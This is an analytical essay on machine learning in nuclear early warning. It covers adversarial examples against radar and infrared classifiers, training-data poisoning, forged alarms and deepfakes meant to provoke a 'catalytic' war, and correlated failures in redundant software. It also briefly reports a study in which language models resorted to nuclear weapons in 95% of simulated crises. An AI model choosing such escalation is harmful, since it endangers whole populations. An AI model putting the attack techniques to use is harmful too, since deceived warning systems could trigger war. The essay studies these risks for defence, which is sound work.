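In August 1964 the White House asked Poteat's group whether someone could have spoofed the radar of the USS Maddox, whose crew had reported a second attack by torpedo boats in the Gulf of Tonkin. Poteat asked about the weather and the boats' movements, got no answers, and after an hour accepted the radar operator's word. President Johnson ordered the bombing of North Vietnam. Poteat later learned that there had been thunderstorms and rough seas and that the radar blips had never formed solid tracks, and he concluded that no torpedo boats had been there. Nobody had spoofed the radar, but Poteat, though an expert in spoofing, had too little data to recognise a natural false alarm.

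Missiles can carry their own means of deception, which American researchers began studying in the early 1950s, according to CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) describes metal-coated balloons that look like warheads to radar and infrared sensors, and chaff that interferes with radar. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of ionised gas more than 400 kilometres wide. In 1963 Pentagon researchers found that much thinner and smaller clouds shifted a radar's estimate of a warhead's position by an average of 4 kilometres.

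Decoys are a greater problem for missile defence than for warning. A missile releases them after its engines have burned for three to five minutes, but satellites and forward radars report a launch within about a minute, so decoys can't hide it. They can still make an attack look larger.

### Small changes chosen against the decision rule

A learned classifier has an additional weakness. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, a paper on recognising vehicles in radar images, define it as

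x̃ = arg max L(f_θ(x′), y), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, f_θ the classifier with weights θ, and L the loss. ε is the largest change allowed, which in their tests was about 3% of the brightness range for each pixel. An attack adjusts the input to increase the loss that training adjusted the weights to reduce. An attacker who wants a particular false verdict, such as "missile", instead minimises the loss for that label.

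The logistic classifier from earlier has weights of 2 for speed and 1.5 for climb, and a threshold of 0.5. If an enemy can shift speed and climb by up to 0.5 each, the sum z can change by at most 0.5 × (2 + 1.5) = 1.75.

| Track | Original score | Score after the worst change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar missile | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Aircraft using its afterburner | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Sunlight on a cloud | 0.007 | 0.04 |

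The classifier now misses the missile and reports the aircraft as a missile. The same deception doesn't work on the cloud because it is too far from the decision boundary.

Much smaller changes are enough when there are many inputs. If an image has 10,000 pixels with weights of equal size, random changes to the pixels mostly cancel, and their combined effect is typically about 100 times that of changing one pixel. If an attacker chooses the direction of every change, the combined effect is 10,000 times that of changing one pixel. The altered image may look no different to a person.

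In early experiments, researchers made image classifiers label school buses as ostriches and a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, uses these cases to argue that a classifier in nuclear early warning might make errors no human operator would. This concern applies even if no enemy is trying to deceive the classifier, since the experiments show that classifiers can rely on features people would ignore. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) found that a network analyzing radar images focused more on the background than on the target.

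### Why the same example fools different models

An attacker without a copy of the enemy's classifier can train a substitute and design the change to fool the substitute. If the change also fools the real classifier, it has "transferred".

Attacks often transfer between models because models trained on similar data tend to learn similar rules. Suppose the attacker's substitute has weights of 1.5 for speed and 2 for climb, and the real classifier has weights of 2 and 1.5. The most damaging change is the same for both because it depends only on whether each weight is positive or negative. Attacks transfer less reliably when the two models depend on different features.

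In the RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured how much an attacker's knowledge matters, using a small image classifier that was 73% accurate on ordinary images.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- |
| The model's exact weights | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
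| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Secrecy helped, but the classifier was still wrong more than 80% of the time. The researchers caution that results will differ for other models. *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports a test in which radar signals altered using several substitute models fooled other models more than 60% of the time.

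### Tests with radar, infrared and tracking

Most radar experiments are simulations. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated metal reflectors placed on and around military vehicles, with the radar's viewing angle unknown to the attacker. When an optimisation program chose the positions of four reflectors, the classifier misidentified 69% of images. With random positions it misidentified 7%, so the extra bright spots alone did not explain the result. When the attacker knew the viewing angle, the attack succeeded 99% of the time. The same reflectors fooled one other network 77% of the time, but for most other pairs of networks, reflectors designed against one fooled the other less often.

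According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody had physically demonstrated such an attack on this kind of imaging radar. Their simulation left out shadows and repeated reflections between the vehicle and the reflectors. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) designed a change that a radar jammer might be able to produce, which is a step towards a physical test.

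*Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains that printed patterns that fool ordinary cameras don't carry over directly to thermal cameras, which record emitted heat. Earlier attacks on thermal cameras used boards of small light bulbs, or materials that emit different amounts of heat at the same temperature. In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a panel of 24 cells whose heat emission they could change electrically, and used it to hide people from detectors. It succeeded 96% of the time in digital tests and 77% in physical tests with a fixed pattern. Switching patterns to suit the background raised physical success to as much as 92%.

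This is good evidence that an infrared attack can work in real conditions, although the targets were people, not missiles. Chen and colleagues also note that fine patterns blur at longer distances. Inconsistent tests make it difficult to compare success rates between infrared studies, according to *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026).

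The drop from digital to physical tests can be much larger. Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested patterns that cut detection almost to zero in digital tests. They then attached printed versions to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The patterns stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve them.

Most of these attacks are meant to hide something. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports physical attacks that also made a classifier assign a label the attacker chose, which is closer to creating a false alarm.

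Trackers, which link detections over time, have their own weaknesses. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) describes how an object can make a camera tracker confuse it with another object just by the way it moves. In missile warning, this confusion could attach a missile's history to a harmless object. *SpoofTrackBench* (2025) simulates radar tracks that drift, have ghost duplicates or appear as mirror images. It also notes that researchers lack standard tests for radar trackers under spoofing, so there is little basis for comparing learned trackers with older ones.

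### Corrupted training data and fused inputs

Data poisoning means corrupting the examples a model learns from. A written rule has no training data to corrupt, though someone could still tamper with the rule or mislead the engineers who write it.

A single wrong label can change a classifier's scores more than a single correct one. Training on one correctly labelled missile raised the logistic classifier's score for it from 0.82 to 0.83. If somebody had labelled that missile "false", the score would have fallen to 0.73, because training makes a larger correction when the score is further from the label. Thousands of correct examples would normally outweigh one wrong label, but data on a new foreign missile might consist of only a few test flights, so each label would matter more.

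In missile warning, an enemy can also influence the training data without breaking into a computer, because its rivals train their classifiers partly on its test launches. If it flew its tests differently from the way it planned to attack, the classifier would learn the wrong pattern even though every label was correct. Automatic retraining, which the Defense Innovation Unit favours for its threat-warning software, would give people fewer chances to notice either kind of manipulation.

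Deceiving one sensor may be enough to mislead a fusion program. Suppose the program multiplies the strength of evidence from each sensor. The satellite data are a million times as likely during an attack as without one, and the radar data are 1,000 times as likely without an attack as during one. The combined evidence favours an attack by 1,000 to 1, although the radar data are evidence against one. A rule that requires every sensor to support an attack would not classify the event as one.

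Fusion software can also discard good evidence. Zhang and colleagues examined the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded its record of her previous movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Nobody had tried to deceive the software, but an enemy could exploit a similar flaw in a fusion program.

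### Hiding an attack and faking one

An adversary may want to hide a real attack or create a false one, and a rule that makes one harder can make the other easier. Suppose an adversary has a 10% chance of deceiving each sensor in either direction, independently of the others.

| Rule for confirming an attack | Chance of hiding a missile | Chance of faking one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor is enough, and there is only one | 10% | 10% |
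| Satellite and radar must both report it | 19% | 1% |
| Either satellite or radar may report it | 1% | 19% |

Dual phenomenology follows the middle row. It protects well against a faked attack, but an enemy can prevent confirmation of a real one by deceiving only one sensor. Confirmation also requires the sensors to agree on a trajectory. If an enemy who deceived both sensors had a one in ten chance of making the reported trajectories match, the chance of faking an attack would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

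Faking a missile is harder still, because a satellite must detect a source that stays as bright as a rocket for minutes, and radar must detect an object where that rocket would have gone. Launching a real rocket would produce both signals, but both detections would be correct. Palladium faked only the radar signal. Its ghost aircraft also had to stay in line with the destroyer and the radar, so a second radar elsewhere would not have shown an aircraft in the same position.

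Hiding a large attack is also difficult, because the enemy has to hide every missile. If it had a 19% chance of hiding each one, and the chances were independent, it would have almost no chance of hiding all 20 missiles in an attack. If the same trick would hide either all of them or none, the chance would stay at 19%. Even then, officers would still see the reports from the sensor that had not been deceived, so the attack would be unconfirmed but not hidden. The enemy would gain time, which could matter a great deal when a president has less than ten minutes.

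Deceiving both sensors into showing a false attack therefore looks harder than preventing one of them from confirming a real missile. Hiding a whole attack from both may be as hard as faking one. These comparisons assume that false data enter through the sensors. An intruder in the computers that receive both sensors' reports could supply matching tracks directly. In 1979 and 1980, officers exposed accidental false data of this kind by checking with the sensor sites. A third party seeking to provoke a war would have to defeat that check as well.

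### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training is the most common defence. While training the model, a program looks for the worst small change to each example and trains on the altered version:

min over θ of the average of [ max L(f_θ(x̃), y) ], with ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε.

*SORA* (2026) describes a variant called TRADES, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when altering the input changes the classifier's verdict. A larger penalty favours resistance to attack over ordinary accuracy.

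Adversarial training can make classifiers substantially harder to fool. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), on software that detects intruders in computer networks, reports that it reduced the average attack success rate from 56% to 25%, though it worked better against some attacks than others. Adversarial training does not always reduce ordinary accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), which tests a classifier of sensor readings from particle-accelerator equipment, accuracy under attack rose by 4.7% to 18.6% and ordinary accuracy rose by 0.4%. The altered examples may have helped there because the original training data were sparse.

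On standard image tests, however, training a model to resist attack while keeping good accuracy on ordinary images often requires millions of additional examples, according to *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025). Missile warning systems don't have millions of real launches to train on. Models that resist attack also tend to be larger and slower. Wickramasinghe and colleagues made theirs up to 18 times smaller while keeping most of the resistance, which could help on a small satellite.

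Zhang and colleagues measured the drawbacks of two other defences. Scrambling the pixels before classification made attacks much less effective, but reduced the model's accuracy by 20%. Dividing the training data among three models, so that engineers could replace one if its weights leaked, made each model weaker. Under the same attack by someone who knew neither the design nor the data, these models were right 10–12% of the time, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

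Certified robustness means proving that no change to an input below a stated size can alter the verdict, rather than testing the classifier against known attacks. For the familiar missile in the logistic example, z is 1.5 and the weights add up to 3.5, so changing each feature by less than 1.5 / 3.5, or about 0.43, cannot take its score below 0.5. Large networks need more elaborate methods, such as randomised smoothing. A program classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common verdict, and a theorem gives the size of change that cannot alter this verdict. Adding more noise can extend the guarantee to larger changes, but it also makes similar objects harder to tell apart. A certificate that covers only small changes would not protect against a convincing ghost missile.

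An enemy can also exploit the trade-off between the two errors. Suppose an enemy could lower a missile's reading by 1 in the earlier threshold example. The defender could restore the original detection rate by lowering the threshold from 3 to 2, but false detections would rise from 13.5 a day to 228. If the enemy then raised the noise readings by 1, false detections would rise to almost 1,600 a day.

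Physical consistency checks add evidence instead of moving the threshold. Suppose false radar tracks appear at random in an area 1,000 kilometres square, and the system accepts only those within 10 kilometres of the position predicted from satellite data. About one in 3,000 will pass. The check is weaker against an enemy who can also predict that position, but the enemy must then deceive both sensors in a coordinated way. Detectors that look for signs of tampering can also help. The 2025 near-infrared study found that existing defences failed against its attack, while a new detector scored up to 99% on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alerts. The researchers designed that detector for their own attack, so it may do worse against others.

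Securing data protects against poisoning and false inputs. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, argues that organisations need to change how they collect, store and use data because of attacks on AI. For missile warning, this could include keeping protected copies of raw sensor readings, recording who labelled each track, and requiring a person to approve new training data. These controls take time and labour but need not reduce accuracy. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks on US Air Force systems.

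### Why strategic warning may be a hard target

Sceptics accept that adversarial examples exist but doubt that an enemy could use them in a war. Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US armed forces than academic research implies. They estimate that a printed pattern might have to be the size of a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft and satellites observe. Even if a pattern worked in 99% of video frames, a detector would still detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it.

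Their radar experiment supports the same conclusion. Simulated reflectors at the centre of vehicles lowered a detector's precision score from 57% to 32%, and retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised it back to 56%. Jammers could have a larger effect, but they can deceive human analysts as well as software, so an enemy would have little reason to limit itself to signals that fool only a classifier.

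Distance is an even greater obstacle in strategic warning. An attacker can't add markings to a rocket plume as it could to a vehicle, and the plume's brightness and path depend largely on the engine and gravity. The attacker would also find it hard to know whether a deception had worked. During Palladium, American linguists listened to Soviet and Cuban communications to learn which false radar targets the operators had seen. An enemy without similar access to a modern warning centre would have to rely on a substitute model, and a state planning a first strike would take an enormous risk by relying on an untested trick.

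The sceptics' argument is strongest when an attacker tries to hide an attack by changing what the sensors see. Zhang and colleagues left deception by decoys to future work, so their findings provide little evidence about deliberately created false alarms. The argument is also weaker when an intruder is already inside the computers. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees that many academic attacks may fail in real conditions, but finds that someone with access can often attack an AI system's software or data more easily than craft an adversarial example. Older warning systems are vulnerable to intruders too, but a learned system also has training data, stored weights and a retraining process to protect. An intruder who altered any of these could cause errors long after leaving the network.

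## False alarms induced by a third party to start a war

An intruder in a warning network could work for a third party and use a false alarm to set two states against each other. A catalytic war is one that a third party starts between two states. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction but is not changed by it.

### The Cold War idea

Strategists took up the idea around 1960, when they expected more countries to acquire nuclear weapons. Herman Kahn's *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards* (1960) describes the usual version, in which a country ranked third, fourth or fifth in the world arranges for the top two to destroy each other and so moves up two places. The physicist Donald Kobe developed the idea further in *A theory of catalytic war* (1962). *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021) describes Kobe's scenario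 as one in which a third party's actions lead two nuclear-armed opponents into war. The victim of an attack blames the wrong state and retaliates, and that state strikes back.

Kahn listed five ways a nuclear war might start, in rough order of probability, and put catalytic war last. Accident came first, though he thought that improbable too. He doubted that any country would risk triggering a catalytic war. More importantly, he expected the United States and the Soviet Union to adopt slow-reacting systems with "a lot of stops in them", which a third party would find hard to set off. Thomas Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) likewise called for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory". In the 1980s Henry Rowen still did not consider catalytic war likely, according to a review in The New York Review of Books, partly because both superpowers had a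 clear interest in avoiding war.

Kahn's main reason was a prediction that came only partly true. Warning systems do have stops, but American and Russian forces are also ready to launch on warning (Dumbacher, 2025, *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*), so all the stops have to fit into a few minutes.

Kahn thought a desperate country was more likely to instigate such a war than an ambitious one. A government already facing ruin has less reason to fear being found out. Kahn imagined India losing a war to China and trying to get the United States to strike China and Russia.

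The political scientist Vipin Narang uses "catalytic" in a different sense. In his account, a regional power with a catalytic nuclear posture uses its few weapons to make a superpower, usually the United States, intervene on its behalf. Unlike the instigator of a catalytic war, which hides its part in a war between others, this state openly seeks help in its own conflict. It chooses this posture if it thinks it has a reliable patron, according to a review of Narang's book published by the Arms Control Association. His examples are Israel in the 1970s and Pakistan in the late 1980s, according to MIT News. *Posturing for Peace?* (Narang, 2010) dates Pakistan's move away from the posture to 1998.

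### Johnson's argument

Johnson argues that AI and cyber tools have made catalytic war more plausible. Terrorists, criminals or groups working for a state no longer need a nuclear weapon if they can trick nuclear states into fighting. His definition includes a simulated attack, such as a false alert, that convinces a state it must strike first. He illustrates the argument with four fictional scenarios.

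| Who acts | What they do | How the nuclear states misread it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A non-state group | Manipulates data or floods social media, and hides its role | Each state blames the other, and one strikes first |
| Terrorists or another third party | Post false satellite images and location data showing one state's mobile nuclear launchers on the move | The other state thinks an attack is coming |
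| Insurgents backed by one state | Send a swarm of small drones to spy on its rival | The rival thinks the state itself sent the drones to prepare an attack |
| Hackers hired by a state | Leak a fake video of a second state's commanders planning a first strike into a third state's intelligence software | The third state escalates, and the second does too because it fears losing its leadership |

In the top row both states are victims, which Johnson calls a "double-sided" attack. In each case he expects the attack to depend largely on psychology. People interpret ambiguous information to fit what they already believe, and in a crisis they may see routine troop movements as threatening.

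The scenarios assume that the two rivals are already in a crisis, that information is unequal, and that the operation is technically feasible now or soon. A sceptic would dispute much of this, so the scenarios describe how such a war could start but give no evidence of how likely it is. Johnson proposes wargames to test how people would respond.

None of the four clearly involves a forged missile track. Even the one that Johnson presents as an attack on early warning relies on false material posted publicly. *Nuclear Proliferation in the Middle East*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, comes closer. It suggests that a third party could use cyber weapons to put false information into a warning system. It also considers a third party that fires real missiles at a nuclear state, which then blames its rival. In that case the sensors would have correctly detected incoming missiles, so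 a perfect missile classifier would not prevent the mistake.

Johnson's real cases involve false stories and messages. In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was fictitious. In 2017 South Korean counterintelligence officials received fake alerts ordering American military personnel to leave the peninsula. North Korea might have taken the order as a sign of an American attack if it had believed it was real. These cases are evidence that fabricated reports can reach officials and that a minister may respond before checking, but not that a government would launch missiles because of one.

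### Five conditions for a forged alarm to succeed

For a forged alarm to bring two states to the point of war, all of the following must hold:

- **Access:** the instigator can put false data or reports where the target state will use them.
- **A believable signal:** the supposed attack looks real to the software and to the officers.
- **No contradiction:** other sources support the alarm, or there is no time to consult them.
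- **Motive:** the accused state has a plausible reason to attack now.
- **No timely denial:** the accused state can't show in time that it is innocent.

If each probability is estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold, the chance that an attempt succeeds is their product. The numbers below are invented.

| Condition | Calm period | Crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A believable signal | 0.3 | 0.3 |
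| No contradiction | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Motive | 0.2 | 1 |
| No timely denial | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| All five | 0.0003 | 0.0063 |

The attempt is 21 times as likely to succeed during a crisis as outside one, even though the instigator is no more skilled. An instigator can wait for a dangerous moment, while the timing of a natural false alarm depends on its causes. Leaders would still have to decide to retaliate.

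Using machine learning in warning systems makes access somewhat easier because it gives an intruder more to tamper with. Some fusion programs may also take in public news and video, so anyone who can post a convincing fake could influence them. Keeping such material out of the program that confirms a launch would prevent fakes from influencing it this way.

A classifier that compares many features might reject a crude forgery that would pass a fixed threshold, but its good record could also make officers more willing to believe a forgery that got through. A skilled intruder would imitate the simulated raid of November 1979 rather than the implausible missile counts of June 1980. Suppose someone forges an alarm once every 1,000 years on average. If natural false alarms occur once a decade, about 1% of all false alarms are forged. If machine learning cuts natural false alarms to one a century,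 the share rises to 9%. The record officers trust would probably contain no forgeries, so it would be weak evidence of how well the system handles them.

The strongest protections against a forged track are still a second, separately processed sensor and a call to the sensor sites. AI might leave more time for these checks, but AI-generated material could also take up that time. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quotes the analyst Herb Lin's warning that AI-amplified disinformation may overload analysts and leave less time for decisions.

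A missile classifier doesn't evaluate motive, so machine learning changes this condition only if the warning system also interprets political information. The instigator can rely on an existing motive during a real crisis, but in a calm period it would need to fabricate one, for example with a false speech. Even then, people who know the accused government could ask why it would attack now. Petrov's doubts in 1983 were partly of this kind.

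Denying an attack gives the accused state limited protection, because a guilty state would deny it too. The accused state has to offer something its rival can check, such as evidence that the missiles are still in their silos. In a shorter version of the article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Johnson acknowledges that a state might expose a fake in time or reassure its rival through a back channel. That is more realistic when the fake is a rumour about moving launchers than when it is a report of a missile ten minutes away. The most reliable proof that an attack was forged is that no missiles arrive, but leaders can wait for that proof only if their forces would survive a real attack.

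Automated retaliation would remove some of these obstacles. War on the Rocks warns that hackers could exploit automated nuclear command to try to start a war between their enemies. If the machine responded to confirmed tracks without considering motive or waiting for a denial, only the first three conditions would matter. In the calm period, the chance of meeting all three is 0.003, ten times the chance of meeting all five. The machine would then retaliate without a leader's decision.

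Replacing the leader with a language model might not restore that check. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated crises. The essay still presents AI launching nuclear weapons as a less realistic threat than others that get less attention.

### False sensor data and false context

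An instigator can forge the sensor data or the political context in which people interpret them. Forged sensor data can start the formal warning process, but to forge them the instigator needs access to a protected network or a way to [deceive the sensors](#deceiving-learned-sensors).

False context, such as a fabricated order, speech or news report, requires neither. It can change how officials interpret a missile track, although it can't produce one.

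Fabricating context has become easy. Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) observe in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* that nearly any actor in a conflict can now generate realistic audio and video of an opponent's leaders. Dumbacher cites a 2022 fake video in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, and a 2023 fake that led people to believe President Vladimir Putin had announced a full mobilisation. The Lowy Institute reports that someone imitated the voice of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to seek information from his counterparts, and that AI-generated half-truths circulated while India and Pakistan were fighting in May 2025. None of these incidents is known to have caused an alarm in a nuclear warning system.

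Dumbacher worries about what happens once an alarm has started. American officials would try to verify it with classified and unclassified sources, including satellite images of military bases, foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news. An instigator could therefore make a false alarm seem corroborated by filling the public sources with fakes beforehand. Dumbacher also imagines a leader who watches a deepfake and then mistakes a Russian missile test for the start of an attack. The president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone, and can see a fake on their phone before any analyst has reviewed it.

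False context released at an arbitrary time is unlikely to coincide with a natural false alarm. If such alarms occur once a decade and a fake is believed for three days, the chance of an alarm in those days is 0.1 × 3/365, or about 0.0008. An instigator would do better to release the fake just before a missile test that the other state had announced, because the sensors would then detect a real launch.

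False context can also produce real warning signs without any missile launch. Kahn described how one side might take precautions after an ambiguous warning, and the other might see them as aggressive and take precautions of its own, until neither could stop. A fake video could start the same sequence. If it led one state to disperse its bombers, the other state's satellites would detect the movement, and a classifier trained to recognise preparations for war might correctly flag it. If the second state then took similar precautions, both would have accurate evidence of a danger that the fake video had created.

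In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* reports that his staff had played pranks on him with AI, and that outsiders probably couldn't have told the results from the real thing. He also said that the government was working to protect its data from attacks by AI agents "that are coming". Bradley did not mention nuclear warning, and he described the attacks on data as a future threat. His warning is still relevant because officials who have learned to doubt every recording may reject a genuine denial as well as a fake speech.

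Dumbacher wants AI kept out of nuclear early warning altogether. That would protect the sensor data from some errors, but it would not stop fakes from reaching officials by other routes. To counter those fakes, Dumbacher recommends tracking where information comes from, labelling machine-generated material and improving crisis communications. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, relies more on institutions than on digital tools to protect against deepfakes. An authenticated hotline, for example, lets a leader check a statement without judging whether a video is real.

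Dumbacher also proposes requiring presidents to confer with congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike. This might not help here, since a president deceived by a false alarm would believe that the other side had struck first. Her alternative, a set period for intelligence officers to validate the information, addresses the problem directly. She thinks the United States can accept the delay because enough of its forces would survive an attack to retaliate.

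### Whether anyone would try it, and whether they could

The oldest objection to this scenario is that the instigator risks ruin. Johnson cites the strategist Fred Iklé, who argued in 1960 that the danger of discovery would outweigh any gain, even for a small power that at first managed to hide its role. Johnson replies that an apocalyptic terrorist group might not care about the risk. Kahn's desperate country might not either. A state could also hire hackers and deny any connection with them.

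But the groups with the least to lose are also likely to have the least skill. Johnson concedes that an attack on a nuclear command network would require reconnaissance, technical knowledge of the system, rehearsal, and an understanding of the target's procedures and backups, which puts it beyond opportunistic or less sophisticated groups. He expects AI to lower the barrier, mainly by making it easier to distort information. AI has already made false context easier to produce, but whether it will do the same for forged sensor data remains a prediction. An attacker would still need to make satellite and radar data agree inside networks that are hard to enter and to practise on.

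No catalytic nuclear war has ever occurred, as Johnson acknowledges. This is some evidence that few actors have both the wish and the means to start one. It is weaker evidence about the future, because convincing fake video is recent and most of the record comes from a period with fewer nuclear states. Johnson developed his argument further in *AI and the Bomb*, but the argument still rests mostly on scenarios.

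An intruder might also start a war without meaning to. Johnson thinks hackers are more likely to steal secrets about a submarine's location or technology than to obtain its launch codes. A state that found hackers in its network during a crisis might not know whether they were spying or preparing to disable its deterrent, and it might blame its rival in either case. Criminals who locked a ground station's computers for ransom could cause a similar mistake, since officers might take the sudden loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

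With a learned system, a third party could also cause a false alarm by accident. A country that poisoned a rival's training data only to hide its own missile tests might also change the scores the system gives other countries' tracks, and so set off a false alarm years later.

Fear of a ruinous war does little to deter intruders like these, because they don't expect to cause one. They also don't try to fake a convincing attack, so each intrusion is less likely to cause a war than a deliberate attempt to start one. But such intrusions could be common enough to make up for this. If they were 1,000 times as common as deliberate attempts and each was a hundredth as likely to lead to war, they would account for ten times as much of the risk. Some experts have proposed that states agree not to use cyber weapons against nuclear command systems. Johnson objects that this would do little to stop non-state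 groups, but it could reduce the number of government intruders whose purpose a rival might misread.

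## Correlated errors across sensors, models and states

Checking an alarm against a second sensor protects against both forged and natural false alarms, but the second sensor's agreement is much weaker evidence if the same cause can produce errors in both. Errors are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if the systems failed independently. Learned classifiers can make errors correlated even when the sensors measure different things.

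### The chance that both sensors are wrong

Let p₁ be the probability that the satellite system reports a missile when there is none, and p₂ the same probability for the radar system. If the errors are independent, the chance that both systems are wrong about an event is p₁p₂. In general it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors. With both error rates at 1 in 1,000, independence gives one joint error in a million. A correlation of 0.1 gives about one in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

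When two sensors have the same low error rate, ρ is roughly the chance that one is wrong when the other is. In this example, with a correlation of only 0.1, radar would confirm about one in ten of the satellite's false reports, instead of one in 1,000 if their errors were independent.

Correlation also reduces the benefit of improving each sensor. If both error rates fall tenfold, joint errors fall a hundredfold when the errors are independent, but only about tenfold when ρ is 0.1.

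The same value of ρ can mean different things at different error rates. If the satellite system is wrong once in 100 events and the radar once in 10,000, ρ can't exceed about 0.1. At that value, every false radar report coincides with a false satellite report, so the satellite adds no protection against the radar's errors.

Missed attacks follow the same formula, but the consequences differ. If each sensor independently misses 5% of missiles, 9.75% of missiles go unconfirmed because at least one sensor misses them, and both sensors miss 0.25%. With ρ at 0.5, the unconfirmed share falls to 7.4%, but the share that both sensors miss rises to 2.6%.

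### Where the correlation comes from

Shared training data is one source of correlated errors. If analysts label radar tracks from satellite reports, a satellite error becomes a wrong label for the radar classifier, which may learn to repeat it. Similarly, if engineers use one simulated attack to generate both infrared and radar training data, both classifiers might give low scores to missiles launched from somewhere other than the simulated site.

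The link is more direct when one model processes both the satellite and radar feeds. It might learn that a radar track usually follows a satellite detection, and so accept a weaker radar track after one. A false satellite detection could then make the model more likely to accept a false radar track. A common supplier can also put the same faulty code in two separate programs, or send both a bad update on the same day.

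Communications can make a single report look like two. The American network sends sensor data over several paths at once to make delivery more likely. The receiving software has to recognise and discard the slower copy, as Hayes describes. The rules for theatre units also cover a "double release", in which a unit reports one missile under two track numbers and must cancel one of them.

Some events, such as a research rocket launch, are also hard for every system to classify, even when the systems share no data, code or staff.

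### Programs written separately that failed together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA paper, showed how hard inputs produce correlation. They imagined a large population of programs that different people had written for the same task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of these programs that fail on it. If engineers pick two programs at random and give them the same random input, then

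probability that one given program fails = average of θ(x)

probability that both fail = average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x).

Two programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Any variation in difficulty across inputs raises the chance that both fail above the square of the average failure probability.

For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard. If 10% of programs fail on each hard input and none fail on the rest, the average error rate is 1 in 1,000. Even if two programs were written independently, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1², or one input in 10,000, the same rate as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.1.

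Taking a majority vote among more programs helps only on inputs that most programs get right. On an input that 10% of programs fail, a vote of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. On an input that 60% fail, a vote of three is wrong 65% of the time and a vote of 11 is wrong 75%. If most classifiers would fail on the opening of a real attack, adding more of them would make the system more likely to miss it. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture such differences between inputs.

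*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, had already reported some evidence from an experiment on a missile-defence problem. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar reflections, decided whether they came from a threat and, if so, signalled for the launch of an interceptor. The researchers accepted a program only after it had passed 200 tests. In 1984 they ran all 27 on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

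The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed together. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. They failed together 325 times, a correlation of about 0.22, compared with about two joint failures expected under independence.

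Many of the shared faults were subtle. More than one student tested whether three points lay on a line by checking whether the angle between them was zero, forgetting that it could also be 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

This is strong evidence against assuming independence, but it doesn't give a correlation that engineers could use for a warning system. The programs were short, and a case counted as a failure if any of 241 results was wrong, even if the launch decision was right. The result means that a combination of programs may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, but Knight and Leveson did not conclude that using several programs is useless.

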